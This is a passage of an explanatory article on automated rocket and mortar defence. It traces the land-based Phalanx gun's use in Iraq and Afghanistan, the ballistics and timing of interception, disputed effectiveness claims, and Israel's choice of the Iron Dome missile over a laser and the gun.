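# Automated rocket and mortar interception from C-RAM to Iron Dome

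## Rockets, mortar shells and the parts of a system that stops them

Counter-rocket, artillery and mortar (C-RAM) defence means shooting down small projectiles, most of them unguided, in the seconds between launch and impact. A radar detects the incoming round, a computer works out where it will fall, and if people or property lie there, the system fires a gun or a missile at it. Two land-based systems have the longest combat records. The US Army sent a radar-directed 20 mm gun to Iraq in 2005 under its C-RAM programme. Soldiers often call the gun itself C-RAM, but its formal name is the Land-based Phalanx Weapon System, because it is a trailer-mounted version of the Phalanx gun that US Navy ships carry against anti-ship missiles. Israel has operated Iron Dome since March 2011. It fires a guided missile, the Tamir, whose warhead bursts close to the target.

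Both systems depend on the same weakness in their targets, which is that for most of the flight nothing is steering them.

### How the projectiles fly

A mortar is a short tube. The crew drops a finned shell down it, and the shell climbs in a steep arc and typically lands a few kilometres away. Common calibres run from 60 to 120 mm, and a crew on foot can carry the smaller mortars. An artillery shell leaves a long gun barrel at much higher speed. The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) gives 20 to 30 km as the general range limit for artillery shells without a small rocket motor.

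A rocket carries its own motor, which burns briefly. The same manual lists common rocket calibres of 57 to 127 mm and ranges of 10 to 40 km, and notes that one launcher vehicle may fire 20 to 40 rockets in a volley. In this field, "rocket" usually means an unguided weapon, while a "missile" can correct its course.

Once the motor burns out, only gravity and the air act on the rocket, so its position and velocity at any moment determine the rest of its path. *Geometric Decomposition-Based Formulation for Time Derivatives of Instantaneous Impact Point* (Jo and Ahn, 2017) deals with the instantaneous impact point, which is where a rocket would hit the ground if its motor cut out now and it fell freely. The paper is written for safety staff at launch sites, who need to know at every second where a failing rocket would come down. A defender needs the same information about an incoming rocket.

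Without drag, a projectile launched over flat ground at speed v and angle θ travels a distance R = v² sin(2θ) / g and stays in the air for T = 2v sin(θ) / g, where g is 9.81 m/s². At 45 degrees, sin(2θ) equals 1, so a rocket with a range of 20 km must launch at √(20,000 × 9.81), or about 443 m/s. It then flies for 2 × 443 × 0.707 / 9.81, or about 64 seconds, and peaks at 5 km. The projectile's weight doesn't affect its range or flight time in these formulas. The table compares this rocket with a mortar shell that lands 3 km away and shows the effect of changing the launch angle.

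| Drag-free case | Launch speed | Launch angle | Peak height | Flight time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket, target at 20 km | 443 m/s | 45° | 5,000 m | 64 s |
| Same rocket, target at 4 km | 443 m/s | 5.8° | 100 m | 9 s |
| Mortar shell, target at 3 km | 172 m/s | 45° | 750 m | 25 s |
| Mortar shell, target at 3 km | 214 m/s | 70° | 2,060 m | 41 s |

The time a defender has depends on more than distance. A rocket with a 20 km range, fired almost flat at a town 4 km away, leaves the defender nine seconds, much less than a mortar shell fired from closer in.

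Because of air resistance, a real rocket has to leave considerably faster than 443 m/s to cover 20 km, and it comes down more steeply and more slowly than it went up. Wind and changes in air density also push it off course. *Prediction and Control of Projectile Impact Point using Approximate Statistical Moments* (2017) treats such disturbances as random noise and calculates the mean and variance of the impact point, so the prediction is a patch of ground with a most likely centre. Some newer artillery rounds may also manoeuvre in flight, according to the U.S. Army manual, and a round that turns late can land well away from where its earlier path pointed.

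### Iraq, northern Israel and Gaza

American bases in Iraq were large, fixed targets. Insurgents could set up a mortar or a rocket rail out of sight, fire over the walls and leave. Harding (2010), in *Base defense a joint effort*, recalled troops early in the war scrambling for cover with "mere seconds to find it". The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes mortars, artillery and rockets as the insurgents' preferred weapons in Iraq and Afghanistan. In June 2004 the military command in Iraq sent the Pentagon an urgent request for a defence. According to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a Pentagon review of the programme, the warning equipment reached Iraq in February 2005 and the gun reached its first base there that May.

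Israel faced the problem on a much larger scale during its war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in the summer of 2006. Uzi Rubin, who had run Israel's missile defence organisation in the 1990s, compiled the figures within weeks in *Hizballah's Rocket Campaign Against Northern Israel* (Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, 2006). Israeli police recorded 4,228 rocket impacts inside Israel between 13 July and 13 August. The rate was about 100 a day at first and doubled in early August. At one point Hezbollah fired roughly 150 rockets an hour, and 250 landed on the day before the ceasefire. Most of the rockets were 122 mm Soviet Grad types with a range of 30 km, or 50 km in an improved version. About 250 were larger types with ranges above 50 km.

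Rubin found that Israeli counterattacks pushed launchers out of the best positions for hitting the city of Haifa and made their fire less accurate, but he saw no serious effect on the rate of fire. Attacking the launchers was therefore not going to be enough. He also found that 972 of the 4,228 rockets, or 23 percent, came down in built-up areas, while the rest fell in open ground. A defence that could tell in flight which rockets were heading for built-up areas would have had to deal with fewer than one in four.

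The fire from Gaza was slower and went on for years. Human Rights Watch's *Rockets from Gaza*, published in 2009, counts more than 4,000 rockets since 2001, and Palestinian groups fired roughly as many mortar shells. Most of the rockets were locally made Qassams. Their makers cooked the fuel from potassium nitrate and sugar, packed the warhead with TNT and fertiliser-based explosive, and made the fuse from a rifle or pistol cartridge. The earliest version carried half a kilogram about 4.5 km. By 2005 the Qassam 3, which was 2 metres long and weighed 90 kg, carried up to 20 kg about 10 km. In 2008 Hamas, the strongest of the armed groups, added factory-made 122 mm rockets, which put some 800,000 people within reach. A few landed nearly 40 km inside Israel. None of these weapons could be aimed reliably.

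### Sirens and shelters

Armies divide air defence into active measures, which destroy the incoming weapon, and passive ones, which reduce the harm it does when it lands. Warning, dispersal, camouflage and thick walls are passive, and the U.S. Army calls them the commander's first line of defence. Both countries used passive measures before interception and still use them alongside it.

Alarms give people little time to take cover. Warning time is the flight time minus the time the radar and computer need to detect the launch, assess the danger and sound the alarm. Color Red, Israel's siren system around Gaza, gave people roughly 10 to 45 seconds, depending on how far they lived from the launch site. In Sderot, the town that Gaza's rockets hit most often, the warning was 15 seconds according to the local Sderot Media Center, which also complained that the system missed launches on cold or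 rainy days and could not detect mortar fire. This account comes from a residents' organisation around 2008 and does not cover later equipment.

Warnings and shelters still greatly reduced deaths. Hezbollah's rockets killed 53 people in Israel in 2006, 41 of them outdoors, and Rubin credited the sirens, the public shelters and a building code that requires a reinforced room in private homes with limiting the deaths. Human Rights Watch also had no doubt that warnings and shelters had held down casualties near Gaza, where rockets killed 15 civilians in Israel over eight years.

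Shelters do not keep ordinary life going, though. In 2006 a million Israelis spent a month in or near shelters, another 250,000 left the north, and most economic activity there stopped. During the three weeks of heavy fighting around Gaza in the winter of 2008–2009, Israel's ambulance service treated 770 civilians after rocket attacks, and 584 of them had shock or anxiety rather than physical wounds. Rubin recommended faster strikes on launchers and an "effective and affordable active defense".

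Alarms are still needed alongside interception. Rider (2008), in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*, reported that the American system had made its hundredth interception by late March 2008 and had given more than 1,500 local warnings since July 2005, or about fifteen warnings for each round it shot down. Knowing where a round will land also lets operators sound the alarm only in the part of a base that is in danger, so everyone else can keep working.

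### From detection to assessment

Every system of this kind runs through the same chain: detect, track, predict, decide, fire, assess.

The radar sweeps the sky and detects a small object that is climbing fast. It then tracks the object by measuring it repeatedly, until it has a series of positions and speeds that belong to one projectile and not to a bird, an aircraft or another rocket in the same volley. The computer extends that track forward to the ground to predict the impact point. It can also extend the track backward to the launch point, so that friendly artillery or aircraft know where to look for the crew that fired.

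To decide whether to fire, the system compares the predicted impact point with a map of the areas the operators want to protect. If the round is going to land in a field, the system does not fire. If it is heading for a defended area, the computer works out where the weapon can meet it, and the weapon fires. The degree of human supervision differs between systems. The radar keeps following the target after the shot, and if the target stays on the same path and enough time remains, the defence can shoot again.

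The American Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar looks in all directions and has a range of about 7.5 km. If one stands beside the target of the 20 km rocket in the table, the rocket is out of range for about the first 44 seconds, which leaves about 20 seconds for the whole chain. The mortar shell fired from 3 km is in range from the moment it leaves the tube, so all 25 seconds of its flight are usable. A radar of this sort can therefore give less warning of the distant rocket than of the nearby mortar shell. This is a good reason to link several sensors, as the U.S. Army does. Its Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control system collects tracks from different radars, matches up those that belong to the same round, sets off warnings and sends engagement commands to the gun.

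### A gun for a base, a missile for a city

The American gun has six rotating barrels and fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 50 to 75 a second. Its search and tracking radars sit on the same mount. *WordDisk's Centurion C-RAM*, a weak source because it is a reprinted encyclopedia entry, gives an effective range of about 2,000 metres. A circle of that radius covers 12.6 square km, but the protected ground is probably smaller because the gun has to hit the target before it gets close. In the drag-free case, the 20 km rocket crosses those last 2 km in under five seconds. The short range suits an airfield or a headquarters compound, and because of it the U.S. Army tells platoon leaders to place the guns in pairs.

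An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a battle management and control centre (BMC) and three or four launchers with 20 Tamir missiles each, which gives it 60 to 80 missiles ready to fire. The BMC is a computer and crew station that uses the radar's tracks to calculate impact points and issues the order to launch. The launchers can stand well apart from the BMC and from each other because they receive their orders over a secure radio link. A Tamir is 3 metres long and weighs about 90 kg. It has steering fins, an electro-optical sensor for finding the target, and a proximity fuse that sets off the warhead when the missile passes close enough to the target.

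Because the missile flies out to meet the rocket, one battery protects far more ground than one gun. The trade publication Army Technology gives about 155 square km, equal to a circle with a 7 km radius and roughly twelve times the area one gun protects. This figure is nominal, since the area a battery can actually cover depends on where the rockets come from and how early the radar detects them.

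The range usually quoted for Iron Dome, 4 to 70 km, is how far away the attacker can be when he launches. The lower limit follows from the flight times above, because a flat shot from inside 4 km can arrive in less than nine seconds, and the radar, computer and interceptor all need part of that time. A good share of mortar fire comes from such distances, which is one reason short-range guns and longer-range missiles are not simply rivals.

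### The layers above Iron Dome

Iron Dome is the lowest of three main layers in Israel's missile defences. Above it, David's Sling intercepts large-calibre rockets, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Arrow, the top layer, intercepts long-range ballistic missiles at very high altitude. The defences are divided this way mainly because the targets travel at different speeds. The formula that gave 443 m/s for a 20 km rocket gives about 3,800 m/s for a range of 1,500 km. The second figure is rough because the Earth curves over that distance, but the difference is large enough that an interceptor built for Grads and Qassams has little in common with one that must stop a missile from Iran.

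Press accounts often confuse the layers of Israel's missile defence. Summarising media reports on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Army Technology writes that Iranian Khorramshahr-4, Fattah and Kheibar missiles evaded Iron Dome and caused casualties in Israel. Those are long-range ballistic missiles, which Arrow is primarily meant to stop, with David's Sling as backup. The missiles that got through count against the defence as a whole, but they are poor evidence of how well Iron Dome stops the rockets it was built for.

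## Defending a base with a gun: C-RAM in Iraq and Afghanistan

Unlike those missile layers, the land-based Phalanx is a point defence, which protects one small place but not a town a few kilometres away. The naval version is the last resort against an anti-ship missile that has got past a ship's other defences. Such a missile flies straight at the ship, and therefore almost straight at the gun, so it barely moves sideways while the gun's radar follows it.

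A base is harder to defend this way. It can be several kilometres across, and a mortar shell aimed at the far end crosses the gun's view at an angle or never comes within range. The shell is also small, with a thick steel case and no engine or electronics to damage, so the gun has to break it open or set off its explosive.

### Bringing the Phalanx ashore

The programme began with a request in May 2004 from the Army's Chief of Staff, according to Rider. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* identifies him as General Peter Schoomaker. The urgent request from the command in Iraq followed in June. Bloodsworth (2009), in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*, gives the programme office's record of what happened next. An Army planning board approved the request in September and paid for a test of whether the idea worked. The test took place in November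 2004 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, as Bloodsworth (2010) adds in *C-RAM*. Senior Pentagon officials saw the results in January 2005, the Army validated the interception capability in April, and the gun was in Iraq by May.

C-RAM was fielded quickly because it used existing equipment. The programme office took radars, a command system and a gun from different services, bought a commercial alarm system, and concentrated on making them work together. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, a 2012 handbook entry, puts the time from first funding to fielding at five months.

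The gun had its first success about ten months later, in March 2006, when it disabled an incoming mortar round. Bloodsworth describes this as the first combat interception by any Phalanx. Navy ships had carried the weapon for about a quarter of a century by then.

Other published accounts give dates that don't fit this record. UK Defence Journal dates the gun's deployment to the summer of 2004, before the Yuma test. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2010) puts the first gun's arrival in late 2006, months after the first interception. The programme office's dates are more reliable because they agree with those of the Pentagon's testers.

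Guns spread slowly. The Pentagon's review for fiscal 2006 listed seven bases in Iraq with the warning equipment and one with a gun. By March 2009, Bloodsworth counted fifteen with the warning equipment and three with guns. The first allied base received C-RAM equipment in May 2006. The British Army used the gun in southern Iraq, and UK Defence Journal shows one firing at Basra in 2009. The US Army's handbook lists Britain and Australia as foreign buyers. US Army air defence soldiers operated the American guns, and Navy sailors maintained them.

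In Afghanistan the warning equipment again came first, from late 2010. Ohio National Guard (2017) dates the arrival of the guns to 2013, while NDTV puts them at Bagram, the main American air base, closer to 2012. The usual threat there was the 107 mm rocket, which HeraldNet's *Gatling guns protect U.S. Afghan bases from rockets* calls cheap and ubiquitous. The guns mattered more as the war wound down because smaller bases were closing and people and equipment were collecting at a few large ones (Woods 2014, *Protecting the force*). Bagram eventually had at least ten guns.

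### What had to change

The gun hardly changed for use on land. Martin (2007), the programme's manager at the manufacturer, Raytheon, claims in the briefing *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* that the mount shares 99.9 percent of its hardware with the naval version. On land, the mount can't draw electricity and cooling water from a ship, so it needs a trailer with a generator, a chiller and a cabin for the operators. The whole load weighs 53,000 pounds (24 tonnes). The crew can control it from several kilometres away over a fibre-optic link.

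Almost every round a Phalanx fires misses, so the Army needed different ammunition to use the gun over land. At sea the misses drop into the water, so the Navy could use the Mk 149, a solid tungsten penetrator with no explosive. That round could kill people below if fired over a base or a city, as Martin's briefing acknowledges. The Army instead chose the M-940, a high-explosive incendiary round that bursts when it hits something and self-destructs about 2,300 m from the gun if it hits nothing. Raytheon, which sells the system, claims in its 2006 data sheet that the leftover fragments cause virtually no damage, but rounds that fail to burst are a separate hazard.

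The third change was in how the gun finds its targets. Its mount carries search and tracking radars that work in the Ku band (wavelengths of about 2 cm) and an infrared camera. A naval Phalanx can fight with those alone, but on land the Army surrounded it with other sensors so that the crew would know about a shell long before the gun could reach it. According to the Army's handbook, these sensors are the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar and the Firefinder radars, which artillery units already used to locate enemy guns. Bloodsworth's diagram of the system adds air defence radars and two kinds of acoustic sensor.

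Popular descriptions often confuse these radars, and some call the gun's own radar the AN/TPQ-36. The AN/TPQ-36 is a Firefinder radar, which stands apart from the gun and sends its tracks to the command system. KuRFS, a later Ku-band radar, is also separate from the gun, and KBR, a contractor that maintains C-RAM equipment, lists the two as different products.

The gun also had to avoid hitting friendly aircraft. A warship can treat a fast object closing on it as hostile, but at an air base helicopters and transport planes take off and land beside the guns all day. Martin's answer was "no-engage sectors", areas of sky into which the gun will not fire and which operators can redraw as traffic moves. In Bloodsworth's diagram, the messages between the gun and the command system include a permit to fire and the tracks of nearby aircraft. According to Rider, C-RAM automatically called off some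 engagements because its rounds might have endangered friendly aircraft. When that happens, the incoming shell lands, so the gun's results depend partly on how many friendly aircraft are nearby.

Bad information about aircraft makes this worse. If two radars report one helicopter as two, the system blocks more sky than it needs to. *Army Awards PD C-RAM for Lifesaving Efforts in Iraq* (Walker, 2010) describes how the programme office linked the radar systems in Iraq so that each aircraft appeared on the screen only once.

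### One shell, one gun

Without air resistance, the steeply fired mortar shell from the earlier table, launched at 214 m/s and 70 degrees from 3 km away, would fly for 41 seconds. If the gun stood right beside the point of impact, the shell would come within 2,000 m of it, roughly the limit of effective fire, with 12.8 seconds of flight remaining.

For the first 28 seconds, the gun can only get ready. During that time, the radars build a track, the computer predicts the impact point, the alarm sounds, the system checks for aircraft, a soldier confirms the target, and the mount turns to face the threat. Raytheon lists a top turning speed of 2 radians per second and an acceleration of 8 radians per second squared, so a half-turn takes about 1.8 seconds, including starting and stopping.

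The gun's rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 m/s. At that speed they take 1.8 seconds to cover 2,000 m, and the incoming shell falls about 180 m in that time, so the gun has to aim well ahead of it. The radar also tracks the outgoing rounds, measures how far they pass from the shell and corrects the aim. Raytheon calls this closed-loop spotting. The correction can't start until the first rounds reach the shell, and the corrected rounds then take almost as long to arrive.

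At its top rate of 75 rounds a second, the gun's rounds are about 15 m apart. The M-940 round has no proximity fuse, so it has to hit the incoming shell. A 120 mm shell coming nose-first has a cross-section of 0.0113 square metres. If the aim is perfect and the rounds scatter evenly over a circle whose radius is one thousandth of the distance (2 m at 2,000 m), the expected number of hits per second is 75 × 0.0113 divided by the area of the circle in square metres. This spread is an assumption, and Raytheon's data sheet gives no figure.

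| Shell's distance from the gun | Time before it lands | Flight time of the gun's rounds | Shell's movement meanwhile | Expected hits per second of fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 m | 12.8 s | 1.8 s | 180 m | 0.07 |
| 1,000 m | 5.3 s | 0.9 s | 150 m | 0.27 |
| 500 m | 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 90 m | 1.1 |

A second of fire at 500 m scores as many hits on average as sixteen seconds at 2,000 m. If the gun fired without a break while the shell fell from 2,000 m to 500 m, it would use about 770 rounds in ten seconds and score two or three hits on average. Even with perfect aim, about one shell in twelve would get through untouched. Real conditions are worse because a 20 mm round is light and loses speed quickly. It takes considerably longer than 1.8 seconds to reach 2,000 m, so the gun has to predict the shell's path further ahead.

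The magazine holds 1,500 rounds, enough for 20 seconds of fire or five four-second bursts before the crew has to reload. This is one reason for placing the guns in pairs. Another is coverage, and Martin notes that a well-placed pair can fire at the same target. Breakdowns are probably a third. NavWeaps cites Navy records from 1997 to 1999 in which Phalanx guns were available only 72 to 81 percent of the time, although those guns were at sea and the figures predate the Army's version.

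A rocket fired almost flat gives the gun far less time. The one in the earlier table, fired from 4 km away, lands after nine seconds and spends only the last four and a half inside the gun's range. To intercept it at 2,000 m, the gun would have to open fire less than three seconds after launch. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), the U.S. Army asked for better detection and interception of rockets fired at low angles. It also wanted a gun with more range and destructive power, or a replacement for it, and put $106 million towards improving the interceptor in fiscal 2011 alone.

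### Warning the people underneath

A base can sound an alarm without a gun, using the same radars and predicted impact point that it would use to fire one. A loudspeaker broadcasts "incoming, incoming, incoming", and anyone in the danger area drops flat or runs for a concrete shelter. The U.S. Army's *US soldiers increase base defense measures on FOB Shank* describes two systems working together at one Afghan base, one that warns and one that shoots.

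C-RAM can warn people over a wider area than its guns can defend. A gun has to be within about 2 km of a falling shell to hit it, but a radar many kilometres away can provide the track for an alarm. According to Walker, the programme office linked more than 40 sensors across six large bases in Iraq, an area of over 90 square km. In many attacks, the radars at the targeted base missed the launch but a radar at another base detected it, so the alarm still sounded at the targeted base.

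Warning equipment is also cheaper to deploy widely than guns, which explains why fifteen bases had it in 2009 when three had guns. The Army later made the same choice for its permanent forces. According to a U.S. Army budget document, it planned warning equipment for all its combat brigades and assigned the existing guns to two battalions.

The best official evidence on whether warning was as valuable as the gun is the Pentagon testers' review for fiscal 2006. It found that sensing, warning and interception together had been "very effective in reducing casualties", and it attributed a significant improvement in the protection of bases to sensing and warning alone. Only one base had a gun at that point, so most of the benefit across Iraq must have come from the alarms and from the shelters people ran to. But the testers published no casualty figures that would separate the effect of warning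 from that of interception.

The alarm also can't help a parked helicopter, a fuel tank, or someone who sleeps through it. Staff Sergeant Alberto Marcillo told the U.S. Army about a night in Iraq in 2007 when explosions woke him in his tent. He thought nothing of them until they came closer and he heard the gun start up and the alarms go off. He threw himself to the ground and heard shells bursting in the air. He believed the gun had saved his life, and the experience led him to become an instructor on the weapon, but lying flat after the alarm also protected him.

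The radars' third use was to find the attackers. In September 2005, six months before the gun's first interception, C-RAM data helped American forces attack two mortar teams. Bloodsworth records eleven insurgents killed and five captured.

### What the combat record counts

The most reliable figure is still the hundred interceptions that the programme's director announced in 2008, or about four a month from the first one in March 2006. Rider reports a mix of projectiles, although some accounts describe all 100 as mortar shells. The director did not say how many incoming rounds the guns fired at and missed, so the figure can't be used to calculate an interception rate.

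The Army has been able to calculate such a rate. Bloodsworth describes a team that worked around the clock to analyse every attack, "successes and failures", and usually finished within a day for the major ones. The results were classified, so the programme office sent them home over a secure satellite link. Their classification makes it hard to check anything published since.

| Claim | Date | Who gives it | Standing |
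| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 interceptions, over 1,500 warnings | March 2008 | Rider, from the programme director | Official |
| Over 2,500 warnings | Undated | Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance | Advocacy group |
| Over 300 interceptions, over 6,600 warnings | After September 2018 | KBR | Contractor's own count |
| 70–80 percent of rounds fired within the gun's range | 2010 | StrategyPage | No source given |
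| "Hundreds of lives" saved | About 2011–2012 | Shephard Media | No source given |

KBR's totals cover only the units that the company supported. Those totals and the count of warnings from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group for missile defence, are both plausible as continuations of the 2008 figures, but neither is an Army total. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman receives C-RAM contract* repeats the claim about lives saved, but outsiders have no way to examine how that figure was reached. In March 2026, the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, in *Američku ambasadu od udara spasilo moćno oružje*, credited the same lobby group with saying that the land-based gun had been used a thousand times. It isn't clear whether that means bursts, attacks or alarms.

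The interception rates deserve the most suspicion. StrategyPage gives no source for its figure of 70 to 80 percent. Army Recognition makes the claim in the same words and repeats the mistaken arrival date of late 2006, so the two pages amount to one unsupported claim. A similar claim, that the guns shot down about 70 percent of indirect fire in Afghanistan, usually traces back to a 2019 Air University Press volume on defending air bases in 2040. The programme office's briefings and the manufacturer's data sheet contain no such rate.

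The claim about Afghanistan also fails a simple check if it covers all the rockets and shells fired at American bases. Only some bases had guns, and a gun can't hit a round that lands 10 km away. KBR's own totals come to about one interception for every 22 warnings. Even if each warned attack was a single round, that would be less than 5 percent of the fire at all the bases with alarms. A rate of 70 percent could still be true of rounds that came within range and that the crew was free to shoot at, but that is a much smaller group, and nobody has published the data to test it.

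On 30 August 2021, as the last American troops prepared to leave Afghanistan, attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport. Defense Daily, citing Pentagon officials, reported that C-RAM destroyed one, three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside the perimeter and did no harm. C-RAM therefore stopped one rocket in five, or one in two counting only those that would have hit the airfield. Major General Hank Taylor of the Joint Staff said the system "did work". That may be true even of the rocket that landed inside, since the defence has no reason to shoot at a round heading for an empty part of the field, but officials didn't say whether that rocket was let through deliberately.

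The gun was still being used in combat in 2026. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iraqi militias allied with Iran began firing at the American embassy in Baghdad. UNN's *US Embassy in Baghdad attacked by Soviet-era 'Katyusha' rockets* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, states that C-RAM shot down one rocket on a Saturday evening in early March and that none fell on the embassy grounds. Shafaq News' *Air defenses intercept rocket targeting US Embassy in Baghdad* reports that another rocket was shot down in mid-March, though its source did not name the weapon used to intercept it.

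The heaviest attack came on 17 March and included drones as well as rockets. A witness told Reuters that the gun shot down two of three drones and that the third hit the compound. A security official quoted in Newsbeast's *Το C-RAM «θερίζει» drones στον ουρανό της Βαγδάτης μέσα σε δευτερόλεπτα* (2026) counted three drones and four rockets, and said at least one drone had crashed inside the compound. Neither account covers what happened to the rockets.

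## Choosing a missile over a laser: the origins of Iron Dome

Israel considered buying the same American gun, and it had a share in a laser that had shot down rockets on a test range. Between 2004 and 2007, its Defence Ministry rejected both and chose an interceptor missile that had not yet flown.

The choice began after four Qassam rockets hit Sderot on 28 June 2004. In August the defence ministry's weapons research administration asked Israeli arms companies how they would stop such rockets in flight. The ministry had considered interceptor missiles several times before, against rockets from Lebanon, and had judged them ineffective and too expensive. From 1996 it worked with the United States on the laser instead. This history comes from the State Comptroller of Israel's *תהליך קבלת ההחלטות לפיתוח ולהצטיידות במערכות להגנה אקטיבית כנגד רקטות קרקע-קרקע* (2009), an audit of how the ministry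 and the army chose their rocket defences. The Comptroller drew on internal minutes and letters but did not examine the engineering.

### Nautilus and Skyguard

The laser, called Nautilus in Israel and the Tactical High Energy Laser in the United States, burned ethylene with nitrogen trifluoride to free fluorine atoms. These reacted with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to form deuterium fluoride molecules, which gave off their surplus energy as infrared light. Mirrors gathered the light into a beam and held it on one spot of the rocket until the heat set off the explosive inside.

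A laser takes time to heat its target. Suppose it has to raise a patch of steel 10 cm across and 5 mm thick by 500 °C. The patch weighs about 300 g, so this takes roughly 75 kilojoules. If 100 kilowatts of light reach the patch and the metal absorbs a third, the heating takes a little over two seconds. The power and absorption are assumptions, but the estimate shows two weaknesses of the weapon. Haze that blocks half the light doubles the time, and the beam can heat only one rocket at a time. A volley of 40 rockets would need about 90 seconds of heating, longer than the 64-second flight of the 20 km rocket in the earlier table.

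In June 2000 the laser destroyed a Katyusha rocket in flight at White Sands, a test range in New Mexico. Over the next four years it shot down more than two dozen rockets there, as well as artillery and mortar shells. But the equipment filled a site the size of a football pitch, and the two countries needed a mobile system. They stopped work on a mobile version in August 2005.

In 2006 Northrop Grumman, the American company behind Nautilus, proposed a successor called Skyguard. It offered to deliver a working system in 18 months for about $180 million, with each shot costing $1,000 to $2,000. The company told the ministry that Skyguard would outperform the cancelled mobile laser, but according to the State Comptroller it did not support this claim with current data. In December 2006 its representative in Israel, Yossi Arzi, wrote that the two designs were almost identical and that the main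 changes served to extend the range.

### Gold's programme

By then the ministry had a missile programme of its own. In October 2004 Brigadier General Daniel Gold, who ran research and development in the weapons administration, had set up a team drawn from all branches of the armed forces. In Israel Hayom's *The gray matter behind the Iron Dome*, an interview after the fighting of November 2012, Gold recalled 24 proposals, including lasers and rapid-fire guns. The team rejected them all. It then combined a missile from Rafael, the state-owned arms maker, with a radar from Israel Aerospace Industries and control software from the little-known company mPrest.

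Price was the main design problem. An ordinary air defence missile costs far too much to fire at a home-made rocket, so the team worked first on a cheap warhead and seeker (the sensor that steers a missile to its target), hoping to build an interceptor for a few tens of thousands of dollars. The team also wanted the weapon to work in any weather, cope with volleys and cover a whole region.

Gold approved the programme on 3 August 2005. He allowed 18 months for research and a demonstration and three years for full development, and he told his staff to overlap the stages. He had no dedicated budget. He told Israel Hayom that he took "a serious chunk" out of a general development fund and that Rafael matched it. He also asked private investors to set aside tens of millions of dollars without telling them what the product was, though he never needed their money.

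### Comparing the three

The war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006 made the question urgent. In August the defence minister, Amir Peretz, ordered the ministry to speed up development of the missile and to keep studying Skyguard. In November the head of the weapons administration, Shmuel Keren, appointed a committee under his scientific deputy, Yaakov Nagel, to compare the options. Its members came from inside and outside the administration and included missile and laser specialists.

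The table lists what the ministry knew, or what manufacturers and planners promised, around the time of the decision. The area given for Iron Dome is a later figure.

| | Phalanx gun | Skyguard laser | Iron Dome missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground protected | Within about 2 km of the gun | One site or small area | About 150 square km per battery |
| Reaction | Fires in the shell's last seconds | Beam arrives at once, then heats each rocket for seconds | Must launch and fly out to the rocket |
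| Cloud | Little effect | Blocks the beam | Little effect |
| Size | One 24-tonne load | Close to the cancelled mobile laser | Separate radar, control post and launchers |
| Cost | About $15 million per pair of guns, cheap ammunition | $1,000–2,000 per shot, claimed | Tens of thousands of dollars per shot, planned |
| Readiness | In Iraq since 2005 | 18 months, claimed | About two and a half years from contract, planned |

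In January 2007 the committee reported a "clear advantage" for the missiles, which included a rival interceptor from Israel Aerospace Industries. It estimated that the laser would cost about ten times as much and judged its performance limited in many ways. Northrop Grumman's price per shot seems to contradict the cost estimate because it leaves out the lasers themselves. Gold estimated that 13 to 15 Iron Dome batteries could cover all of Israel and that a laser defence would need far more units.

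According to their timetables, Skyguard would have been ready about a year before Iron Dome. The State Comptroller quotes the committee as saying that Skyguard might save only a few months, at very high cost and with an unclear chance of success. The committee also admitted that it had worked quickly and that its data were uneven, since some systems had been in development for years while others, including Skyguard, were based on immature proposals.

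In July 2007 two former air force commanders, David Ivry and Herzl Bodinger, went to see the new defence minister, Ehud Barak, together with Arzi and Uzi Rubin, whose count of Hezbollah's rockets appeared earlier. They wanted him to continue Iron Dome and develop the Skyguard laser at the same time. Other supporters of the laser argued that it cost little to fire and could not run out of ammunition. The second point is only partly true of a chemical laser, which uses up fuel with every shot.

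Barak sided with the committee and told the ministry to work instead on a solid-state laser, which runs on electricity. Iron Beam came many years later. It shot down rockets, mortar shells and drones in tests, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Beam Laser Defense System Wins Prestigious 2026 Aviation Week Laureate Award* (2025).

The ministry also checked whether it could bring the old Nautilus to Sderot as a stopgap. A delegation flew to the United States in March 2008, and Northrop Grumman's staff advised against using the test equipment in its existing condition. The ministry's director general told Barak there was no point in shipping it.

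### The gun as a stopgap

The gun was the only one of the three that was ready. In January 2006 the Israeli air force called it the most mature system for defending a single point, but complained that it lacked the data to judge the gun's performance. Eighteen months later Barak asked whether the ministry could field a system within a year and a half that would stop at least some of the rockets, especially those aimed at sites such as power stations. The weapons administration answered that Phalanx would suit such sites, but that using it in Sderot would create safety risks, damage the environment and be very expensive.

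Several retired officers thought this was an excuse. Two former heads of Israel's anti-aircraft forces, Yair Dori and Eitan Yariv, believed that three or four gun batteries would give Sderot reasonable protection, according to the newspaper column *Inside Intel missile defense conundrum* (2008). A former ministry official, Avi Weinrib, put the number at 25. If a battery meant one pair of guns at the quoted $15 million, the officers' estimate came to $45 to $60 million and Weinrib's to $375 million. Dori wanted to start with 48 guns the army had in storage, but without C-RAM's radars and software, those old guns would have been much less effective than the ones in Iraq.

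American defence officials also favoured Phalanx. They doubted that Iron Dome would work and regarded their own gun as cheaper and more accurate. Unlike Iron Dome, it had a combat record. A joint committee of the two governments, which worked from November 2007 to April 2008, recommended that Israel look further into the gun for point defence. However, the Americans never handed over the classified performance data, and Israel sent its formal request only in July 2008. The State Comptroller noted that by then about three years had passed since the air force began its study, and urged the ministry to hurry. That criticism is fair, because the strong case against guns as a national defence did not justify taking so long over a few of them for a power station.

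### Too close to Gaza

The most serious technical objection to Iron Dome concerned Sderot, which lies less than a kilometre from the Gaza border at its nearest point. Critics argued that a rocket would land there before an interceptor could reach it.

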